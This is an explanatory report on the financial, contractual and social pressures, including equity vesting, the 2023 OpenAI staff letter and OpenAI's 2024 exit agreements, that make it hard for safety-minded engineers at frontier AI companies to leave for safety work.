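# Why safety-minded engineers at frontier AI companies find it hard to leave for safety work

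## The engineers, the jobs and the choice they face

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of the engineers and researchers there think the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe, possibly on the scale of human extinction. People who share this worry disagree about whether leaving does more good than staying. A few have left for work that aims to reduce the danger, while others have stayed because they think they do more good from the inside. Many say nothing in public, so outsiders cannot tell what they would do if leaving were easier.

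Nicholas Joseph, an early Anthropic employee, is responsible for training the company's models. In July 2026, some of Anthropic's early staff signed an online petition urging the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development. In the petition, Joseph noted that AI was now doing the development work itself and wrote that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society", according to New York Times reporter Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Joseph has this concern while training the company's models, but that is not evidence that he wants to leave.

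Joseph does capabilities work, which is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. Safety work is research, engineering, policy or evaluation whose main aim is to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and people do it both inside and outside the companies. In its detailed guide to both kinds of work, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since updated), the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies, including sales and fundraising, speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. It thinks that, among technical jobs, training ever larger models contributes most, while fine-tuning finished models and building products on them contribute less.

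The two kinds of work can be hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely regarded as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the field. An engineer working on a similar technique can sincerely describe the job as either kind.

### Four moves that people run together

An engineer gives up the least by moving to a safety team in the same company. She keeps her colleagues and normally her share grant, and she may get stronger models and more computing power than anywhere else. But she also stays under the same management. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for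 different roles.

Moving to another frontier AI company is different from leaving for safety work, though news reports may describe both as departures over safety. Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over differing views on safety. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported. An engineer who makes this move may trust the new employer more but still work on making models more capable.

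She can leave the companies altogether and do safety work at a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. METR and Apollo Research are nonprofits that develop tests for dangerous capabilities in models. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project. The examples of Leung and Kokotajlo come from 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page that invites company staff to take the organisation's career advice and so naturally features moves that turned out well. If she still holds shares in her old company after resigning, employers who value independence may worry about hiring her.

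An engineer who leaves the field stops contributing to capabilities work, though she doesn't add to the number of people working on safety. That may be enough if her main objection is to taking part in capabilities work. A less drastic option is a job at a company that builds AI products, for example in medicine, without advancing the most capable models.

### How the pay works

An engineer receives her salary as she earns it, but her share grant vests, or becomes hers, over several years and only while she stays. At OpenAI, the grant is much the larger part of average pay. It consists of either shares or options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years and add a vesting cliff, a minimum period of service before any shares vest. The cliff is usually one year, after which a quarter of the grant vests at once, according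 to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received a grant on these terms in 2024, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* notes that start-ups have used the cliff for decades to keep people from leaving early. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change makes it cheaper to leave in the first few months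 but doesn't help someone in her second or third year.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer joins a company that grants her 48,000 shares worth $50 each, or $2.4 million in all. The shares vest over four years, in equal monthly parts after a six-month cliff.

| She leaves after | Shares she keeps | Shares she gives up | Shares she would keep with no cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 48,000 | 4,000 |
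| 6 months | 6,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 |
| 24 months | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

If the share price triples to $150 by month 24, the unvested half of her grant, which she would give up by resigning, is worth $3.6 million. That is more than the entire grant was worth on the day she signed. At a company that grows this fast, the cost of resigning can rise for years even as the number of unvested shares falls. This effect is the core of "golden handcuffs", pay that makes leaving costly.

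Vested shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash. Shareholders usually wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges on its own terms. OpenAI made employees wait two years before selling. In October 2025 it raised its cap on each person's sales from $10 million to $30 million, and more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, with about 75 selling the full $30 million, according to Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Anthropic set much tighter limits in its May 2025 buyback, which let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* put a further Anthropic sale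 in April 2026 at about $4.66 billion.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ruled out a listing in 2026, so OpenAI's staff still depend on share sales that the company arranges.

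### What the companies pay, and what the alternatives pay

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, citing the Wall Street Journal for the average. Fore also reported that salaries for many roles began above $200,000. Some technical salaries there exceed $500,000. Researchers whom several companies want can receive much more than the average, and Meta offered a few of them packages of $300 million in 2025.

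At Anthropic, the rise in the share price matters more than the size of any year's grant. According to the New York Times analysis that Weinberg describes, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would hold, on average, about $66 million of stock once it had all vested. If she had joined in November 2024 on a standard four-year schedule, half of the grant would have vested by the listing. Resigning that week would have meant giving up the other half, worth about $33 million.

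Estimates of employees' equity across the whole workforce differ widely. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of equity at the listing price, an average of $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 96 per cent of them hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million. Sacra assumed a lower company value and counted only vested shares. Its estimate is more useful for someone thinking of resigning, because employees lose their unvested shares when they leave.

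Anthropic's filings give a rougher but more reliable measure of the financial incentive to stay. At the end of September 2026, holders of the company's options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion or so depended on people continuing to work there. Executives and early hires hold a large part of it, so it would be wrong to divide it evenly among the staff. It also excludes restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Most of these require four years' service, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reported, and they also depended on the company going public.

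Safety employers outside the companies cannot compete with this pay. 80,000 Hours writes that government institutes are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they pay less, but it doesn't say how much less. Nonprofits, universities and government departments also have no shares to grant, so whatever salary an engineer negotiates there, she loses the stock compensation that averaged $1.5 million a year at OpenAI.

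Some engineers who stay for the money want to give it away. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic matches employees' pledges of shares to charity three to one for those hired before 17 May 2024, up to half of their vested holding, and one to one for later hires, up to a quarter. An engineer who wants to fund safety research can therefore calculate that another year of vesting will pay for several researchers. She may be right, but if she would find it painful to resign, she also has a motive to believe it.

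### Pressure, exit and voice

An employer controls an engineer's pay and also sets the terms on which she leaves. Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged departing staff from criticising it by threatening them with the loss of even their vested shares. Colleagues can change her mind with good arguments, but they can also cause value drift, a change in her aims or beliefs that comes from her surroundings and not from arguments she would endorse. The safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advisers and forum writers who treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. It recommends some jobs inside the companies as among the best available and condemns others, so she can find respected people who would support her whether she stays or leaves.

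The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* introduced the standard terms for the two basic responses to an organisation one objects to. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change things by speaking up. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but if the most critical members leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to complain.

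Large unvested grants make it harder for engineers to leave and also weaken their influence inside the company, because managers know how much an engineer who threatens to resign would lose by leaving. Speaking up can still work. According to 80,000 Hours, current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments.

### What the evidence can support

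Most of what the public knows about this choice comes from people who left. They know the companies first-hand, but many have something at stake. Those who founded nonprofits need donors, and those who joined rival companies have a reason to think poorly of their old employer. Giving up money to leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested, is some evidence that a person means what they say, but not that they are right. Advisers have interests too. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

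Company filings are more reliable on pay but contain almost nothing about motives. SignalFire found that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. These figures don't show whether people stayed because they were content or because they were waiting for more shares to vest. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said after the listing that Anthropic had lost very few people and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His company trades in such shares, and he was describing other people's reasons. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether it would free staff to leave, which was still an open question.

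Nearly all of this leaves out people who wanted to leave but stayed. 80,000 Hours writes that some employees do not leave as soon as they think they should, but it does not count or name them. They have strong reasons to keep quiet while they work at the company and their shares are vesting, so accounts of how hard it is to leave come mainly from people who left. These accounts could understate the pressure to stay if those who stayed faced more of it, or overstate it if many of them changed their minds for good reasons and have no complaint.

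## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's employees threatened to resign together unless he returned. Within two days they had most of what they wanted, though they had not asked for more caution. Everyone, including the safety teams, had only hours to decide whether to join a public list of names, and a share sale worth millions of dollars to some of them depended on the outcome.

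A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, an arrangement meant to keep investors from taking charge. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that day. On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return failed, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then promised jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

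### How the count rose

The Information (2023) reported Microsoft's offer at 12.17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 November and first reported the staff letter at 6.49 a.m. The signatories accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman.

The earliest widely reported count was 505 signatures. Tech Monitor put the staff at 700, but other reports put it at about 770, which would make 505 about two-thirds of the company. Also on Monday, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) gave a figure of about 600. By 3.43 p.m. Pacific time, more than 700 had signed, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to people with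 direct knowledge of the matter cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, although he sat on the board and had helped to remove Altman three days earlier. Staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his position, and he apologised publicly before signing. The pressure therefore reached even the chief scientist, who had more reason than almost anyone to stand by the board's decision.

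OpenAI reinstated Altman on 22 November with a new interim board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

### The share sale

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. That was about three times the $28 billion valuation of the previous April, HRKatha reported, so shares worth $500,000 in April would have sold for roughly $1.5 million. Investors had committed up to $1 billion, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. Split evenly among 770 people, that would be $1.3 million each, although some of the sellers no longer worked there.

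*OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to go through, or expected a lower price if it did. Two days later, Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. After his return revived the sale, employees got an extra month to opt in, until 5 January 2024, and it closed at the full $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

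### Why people signed

In December 2023 Business Insider published interviews with current and former employees, and two other outlets summarised them. Sohail reported in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that some employees had felt pressure to sign, but did not say who applied it or how. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee described the threat to join Microsoft as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

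It makes sense that the threat was a bluff, because carrying it out would have been expensive. A typical equity package at OpenAI was worth $2 million over four years, and Microsoft's promise to match people's pay was only verbal. One employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate them for their lost shares. So money explains why employees wanted Altman back much better than it explains why they would want to follow him. DailyAI adds that some staff really were ready to leave, but for other AI start-ups. The board never found out how many would go, though The Irish Times reported that it was prepared to.

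Loyalty explains some behaviour that money does not. Three researchers resigned with Brockman on Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a Microsoft job to take. But they were a small group close to the leadership, and they had somewhere else to work. By the next morning Brockman was at Altman's house designing a backup company called "Phoenix", according to Farnam Street's summary of a later interview with him.

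An employee could also distrust the board without much liking Altman. The directors had dismissed a successful chief executive without giving a public example of what he had done wrong, and they appointed two interim replacements in three days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, did not explain the decision more fully until May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes, and that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Toner had lost her seat over the dismissal and was defending her own decision, but her account of employees' fear fits what some of them told Business Insider.

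Staff also faced the possibility that OpenAI would collapse. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. Rival companies were trying to recruit the staff, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match their salaries. An employee who stayed while her colleagues left would have kept her job and her shares in a company with hardly anyone in it. She could find that alarming without admiring Altman or being greedy, and each new signature on the letter made it look more likely.

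These motives are hard to separate because Altman's return would satisfy all of them. The evidence that money was a motive is the most direct, since employees volunteered it even though doing so could hurt their reputations. But it comes from only a handful of people, and it is unclear how many of the 747 signatories they represented.

### How a few signatures can become hundreds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of situations in which people watch what others do before they act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 5 waits for five others. The model applies whatever the reasons for people's thresholds. One employee may fear standing out, while another may think a letter is pointless unless many people sign it.

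Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to sign a letter, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first. Her signature is enough for the colleague with a threshold of 1, and their two signatures are enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2. This continues until all ten have signed.

Now suppose the second employee is slightly more cautious and waits for two signatures instead of one. The first employee still signs, but nobody else is willing to be second, so the letter ends with one name.

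| Thresholds of the ten employees | Number who sign |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, **10** | 9 |

F(n) is the number of employees whose threshold is n or lower. When n employees have signed, the count next rises to F(n), and it stops rising when F(n) = n. In the top row, F(n) is one more than n until everyone has signed. In the middle row, F(1) = 1, so the count stops at one. In the bottom row, everyone signs except one employee, who would need ten colleagues to sign before her and has only nine.

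The top and middle rows differ in only one of the ten people, yet an outsider would see a united workforce in one and a lone malcontent in the other. Even where all ten sign, only one would have signed without seeing another name.

The OpenAI letter could have spread in this way. Colleagues and journalists were following the number of signatures, and the signatories included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whose name may have influenced her staff more than a peer's. Sutskever's reversal, which "changed everything" according to Farnam Street's summary of Brockman's account, may have lowered many employees' thresholds for signing at once.

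But the published counts do not prove that a cascade took place. About 500 people had signed by the time the first reports appeared, and no public record shows the order in which they signed. The count rose during Monday, but some of the later signatories may simply have been asleep when the news broke, before seven in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

### What 747 signatures can show

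In all, 747 people were willing to sign the letter. That made it doubtful that the board could keep the company running, since losing even a third of the staff would have been a disaster. The number of signatures is much weaker evidence of how many signers privately agreed with the letter.

Support for the letter could have been much lower than the 97 per cent of staff who signed it. If everyone who supported the letter signed it, the 23 people who did not sign were all opposed. If half of all opponents refused to sign, there were 46 opponents and support was about 94 per cent. If one in ten refused, there were 230 opponents and support was about 70 per cent. If one in twenty refused, there were 460 opponents, which was most of the company. The signature count is the same in all three cases, so choosing between them requires knowing how much pressure people felt. The interviews establish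 only that some people felt it.

The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI #8*, in June 2024, that the 95 per cent approval figure was "meaningless" if employees had signed to protect themselves. He is right about private opinion if the pressure was severe, but he had no measure of it. The Friday resignations show that at least some of the support was real.

The 23 employees who did not sign did not necessarily oppose the letter's main demand, either. Some may have been ill or on holiday, and a person could agree with the demand but refuse to sign. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, posted that the board should resign, his name was still missing from the list.

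### Safety staff who signed or declined

Safety researchers seem to have been slower to sign than their colleagues. When the published list had 702 names, about 91 per cent of the staff, outside observers checked it against the author list of a 2023 OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Five of the nine authors still at the company had signed, including Sutskever. Leike, Leo Gao, Jeff Wu and William Saunders had not. Nine people are a very small sample, and any of the four may have been among the 45 or so who signed later that day.

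Several of these researchers later left. Sutskever stayed on the payroll but never returned to work, and he and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike went to Anthropic. Saunders and Wu were among twelve former employees, most of them from safety and policy roles, who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the twelve said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. People who had left were evidently able to oppose the company against their own financial interest, but they no longer had to face their colleagues at work.

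Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, is the best-documented case of an employee who refused to sign the letter. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that there had been pressure to sign. According to thezvi's summary of the interview, he agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter did not insist on an independent board to replace it.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner a few months after the letter. It said this was because he had leaked sensitive information, which he denies, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that he was dismissed rather than warned because he had shared a memo on poor security with the board. He says that before dismissing him, it also questioned him about his team's loyalty and his actions during the November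 crisis.

Aschenbrenner's account is one-sided and he has a grievance, although OpenAI had not publicly disputed it more than a week after the interview. He blames the memo for his dismissal, so even if his account is accurate, it does not show that he was fired for refusing to sign the letter. It does suggest that managers still cared months later about who had signed, and a colleague who had signed out of caution could conclude that she had been sensible. He was dismissed just before his vesting cliff, when he stood to lose close to $1 million in equity. OpenAI offered to let him have the shares if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

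## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI asked people who resigned, as well as Aschenbrenner, to sign exit documents in return for shares. Until May 2024, those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* on 17 May, the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. On 22 May she published a second article in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

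### How the agreements worked

When an engineer with vested shares resigned from OpenAI in early 2024, the company told her in a separation letter that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Releasing her claims meant giving up the right to sue the company over past disputes. The papers also contained a non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep company information secret, and a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Technology companies routinely ask for non-disclosure, but a non-disparagement agreement covers much more, because a remark can be disparaging even if it is true and reveals nothing confidential.

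A departing employee could have far less than 60 days to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

Employers usually offer departing staff extra severance pay in exchange for promises like these, but OpenAI offered only the shares that employees had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

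The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity gave OpenAI this power. Under them, a former employee lost her vested shares if she did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested shares to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell shares in its tender offers.

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new documents in which it dropped the threat to cancel his shares but warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still have owned the shares but would have had no practical way to sell them while the company remained private.

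The agreement was also secret. Anyone who signed it would break it just by acknowledging that it existed, so former employees could not tell a journalist or a new employer why they had nothing to say about OpenAI. Outsiders could not know whether they were content or bound by a contract. The secrecy also made it harder for current employees to find out what they would face when they left. Piper's sources said her first article caused a firestorm inside OpenAI, which suggests that most of the staff had not known about the agreement. Piper reported that most former employees gave in and signed, though she gave no count.

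### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, partly to forecast AI progress. By 2024 he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He says he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

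Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an interview that the NZ Herald republished, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Time put the sum at about $2 million. When a LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that safety funders compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that it was unclear how to value the equity but that it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, losing the equity would have left the family with about $300,000 at most.

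In the same discussion, he said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future. He did not yet know what he would say, was a bit scared of media attention, and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was also still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined the company. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for a freedom he had no immediate plan to use, so his refusal is hard to explain as a bid for publicity.

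Another participant asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Someone replied that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety, especially in policy. A commenter who had signed several of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, for a month's work and some visits, thought this was too harsh a rule for ordinary confidentiality agreements. But he agreed that signing a secret non-disparagement agreement should probably disqualify people from roles where others might take their silence about a company as approval.

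If safety employers shared that view, the agreement was worst for the people who wanted to leave for safety work. They could lose the jobs they were leaving for if they signed, but without signing they could lose the savings that would have made a lower salary bearable.

### OpenAI's reversal

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

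Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said that he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never used it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made these explanations harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into them without his knowledge. His signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers that they do not read closely. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the separation letter he signed stated the 60-day condition in plain language.

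Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he was also the one among the 12 who said a large part of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms, or any promise not to recruit its staff, according to CNBC. It made an exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the company as releasing "a majority"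 of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many remained bound.

Nobody has publicly contradicted the claim that OpenAI never took back vested shares, and if it is true, Kokotajlo kept his. But the claim is weak evidence of how much pressure people felt, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it.

OpenAI was also less clear about share sales. It told Piper that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper asked the company to go beyond this statement about price and commit to never excluding anyone from a sale for criticising OpenAI or refusing to sign a document.

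### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

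1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
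4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle would also rule out excluding critics from share sales. The fourth is the most demanding, because companies would have to tolerate leaks. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until it did.

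Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current or former Google DeepMind employees | 2 | 0 |

Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI employees feared retaliation. The company had already withdrawn its exit terms, so their anonymity suggests they were worried about something other than those terms, such as their jobs or their standing with managers. Two former employees also stayed anonymous and did not publish their reasons. The group is small, and people willing to sign such a letter are unusual.

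OpenAI responded that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar representing the group without charge, argued that employees could not act as a line of defence if they faced retribution for speaking.

### What protects employees now

Since then, lawmakers have done more for people who report a danger than for people who leave and criticise their employer.

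California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI companies to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger, or to punish them for reporting one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

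SB 53's protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, but an engineer who makes training runs more efficient may not. That engineer could still use California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority, so it does not cover interviews with journalists.

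Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people nationwide who report AI-related dangers or violations, even if the conduct they report breaks no existing law. That would close the gap the letter's signatories complained about. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, though its status may have changed since.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers both current and former workers. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. But an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company cannot assume it covers her.

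None of these laws clearly protects the kind of criticism that former employees most often make. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was giving his opinion of the company's priorities and did not allege a crime or identify a specific danger. A former employee's freedom to say this depends mainly on what they have signed and on the company's policy.

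OpenAI has removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Companies can revise such policies much more easily than they can avoid complying with a law.

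OpenAI let former employees take part in its October 2025 share sale, so it does not exclude people simply for having left. The sale does not show whether OpenAI has ever excluded an individual critic.

### How far the contracts explain reluctance to leave

The old agreements made it expensive to leave and speak out, but added much less to the cost of leaving quietly. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example, with 48,000 shares worth $50 each, had worked at OpenAI and resigned after 24 months, with half of her grant vested.

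| Her choice | Vested shares, $1.2 million | Unvested shares, $1.2 million | Free to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and sign, old terms | Keeps them | Loses them | No |
| Leave and refuse, old terms | Could lose them | Loses them | Yes |
| Leave, new terms | Keeps them | Loses them | Yes |
| Stay | Keeps them | Earns them over two more years | Within limits set by her employer |

An engineer who leaves always loses her unvested shares, and OpenAI's reversal did not change that. The old terms would have discouraged her from resigning mainly if she wanted to speak about OpenAI afterwards or needed to be free to do so in her next job. Many people who leave for safety work are in that position, particularly in policy. An engineer who planned to do technical research and say nothing about OpenAI could sign the exit agreement and keep her vested shares.

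The terms could affect an employee's decision to leave only if she knew about them. Employees tended to assume that they would always keep their vested shares, according to Vox, and the agreements barred people who had signed from warning them. The terms probably surprised many people who had already decided to leave.

Several safety staff resigned while the old terms were in force. Saunders left in February 2024, Kokotajlo in April, and Sutskever and Leike in May. Leike published his criticism on 17 May, six days before OpenAI released its former employees from the terms. So the terms did not stop everyone from leaving or speaking out, though nobody knows how many others they deterred.

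More people spoke out after the reversal, but it is hard to say how much the reversal contributed. The New York Times reported that the exits of Sutskever and Leike had also encouraged former colleagues to come forward, and those exits and the reversal all happened within about ten days. Kokotajlo said in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He was a critic of the company, and his count includes people who left before the terms changed as well as after, so it cannot show that the change prompted anyone to leave.

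Confidentiality agreements still restrict people who have left. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said he had met many people who found the legal limits so unclear that they shared almost nothing about their former employers, even if they had never agreed not to criticise them. People in that position may stay silent about things they are legally free to discuss.

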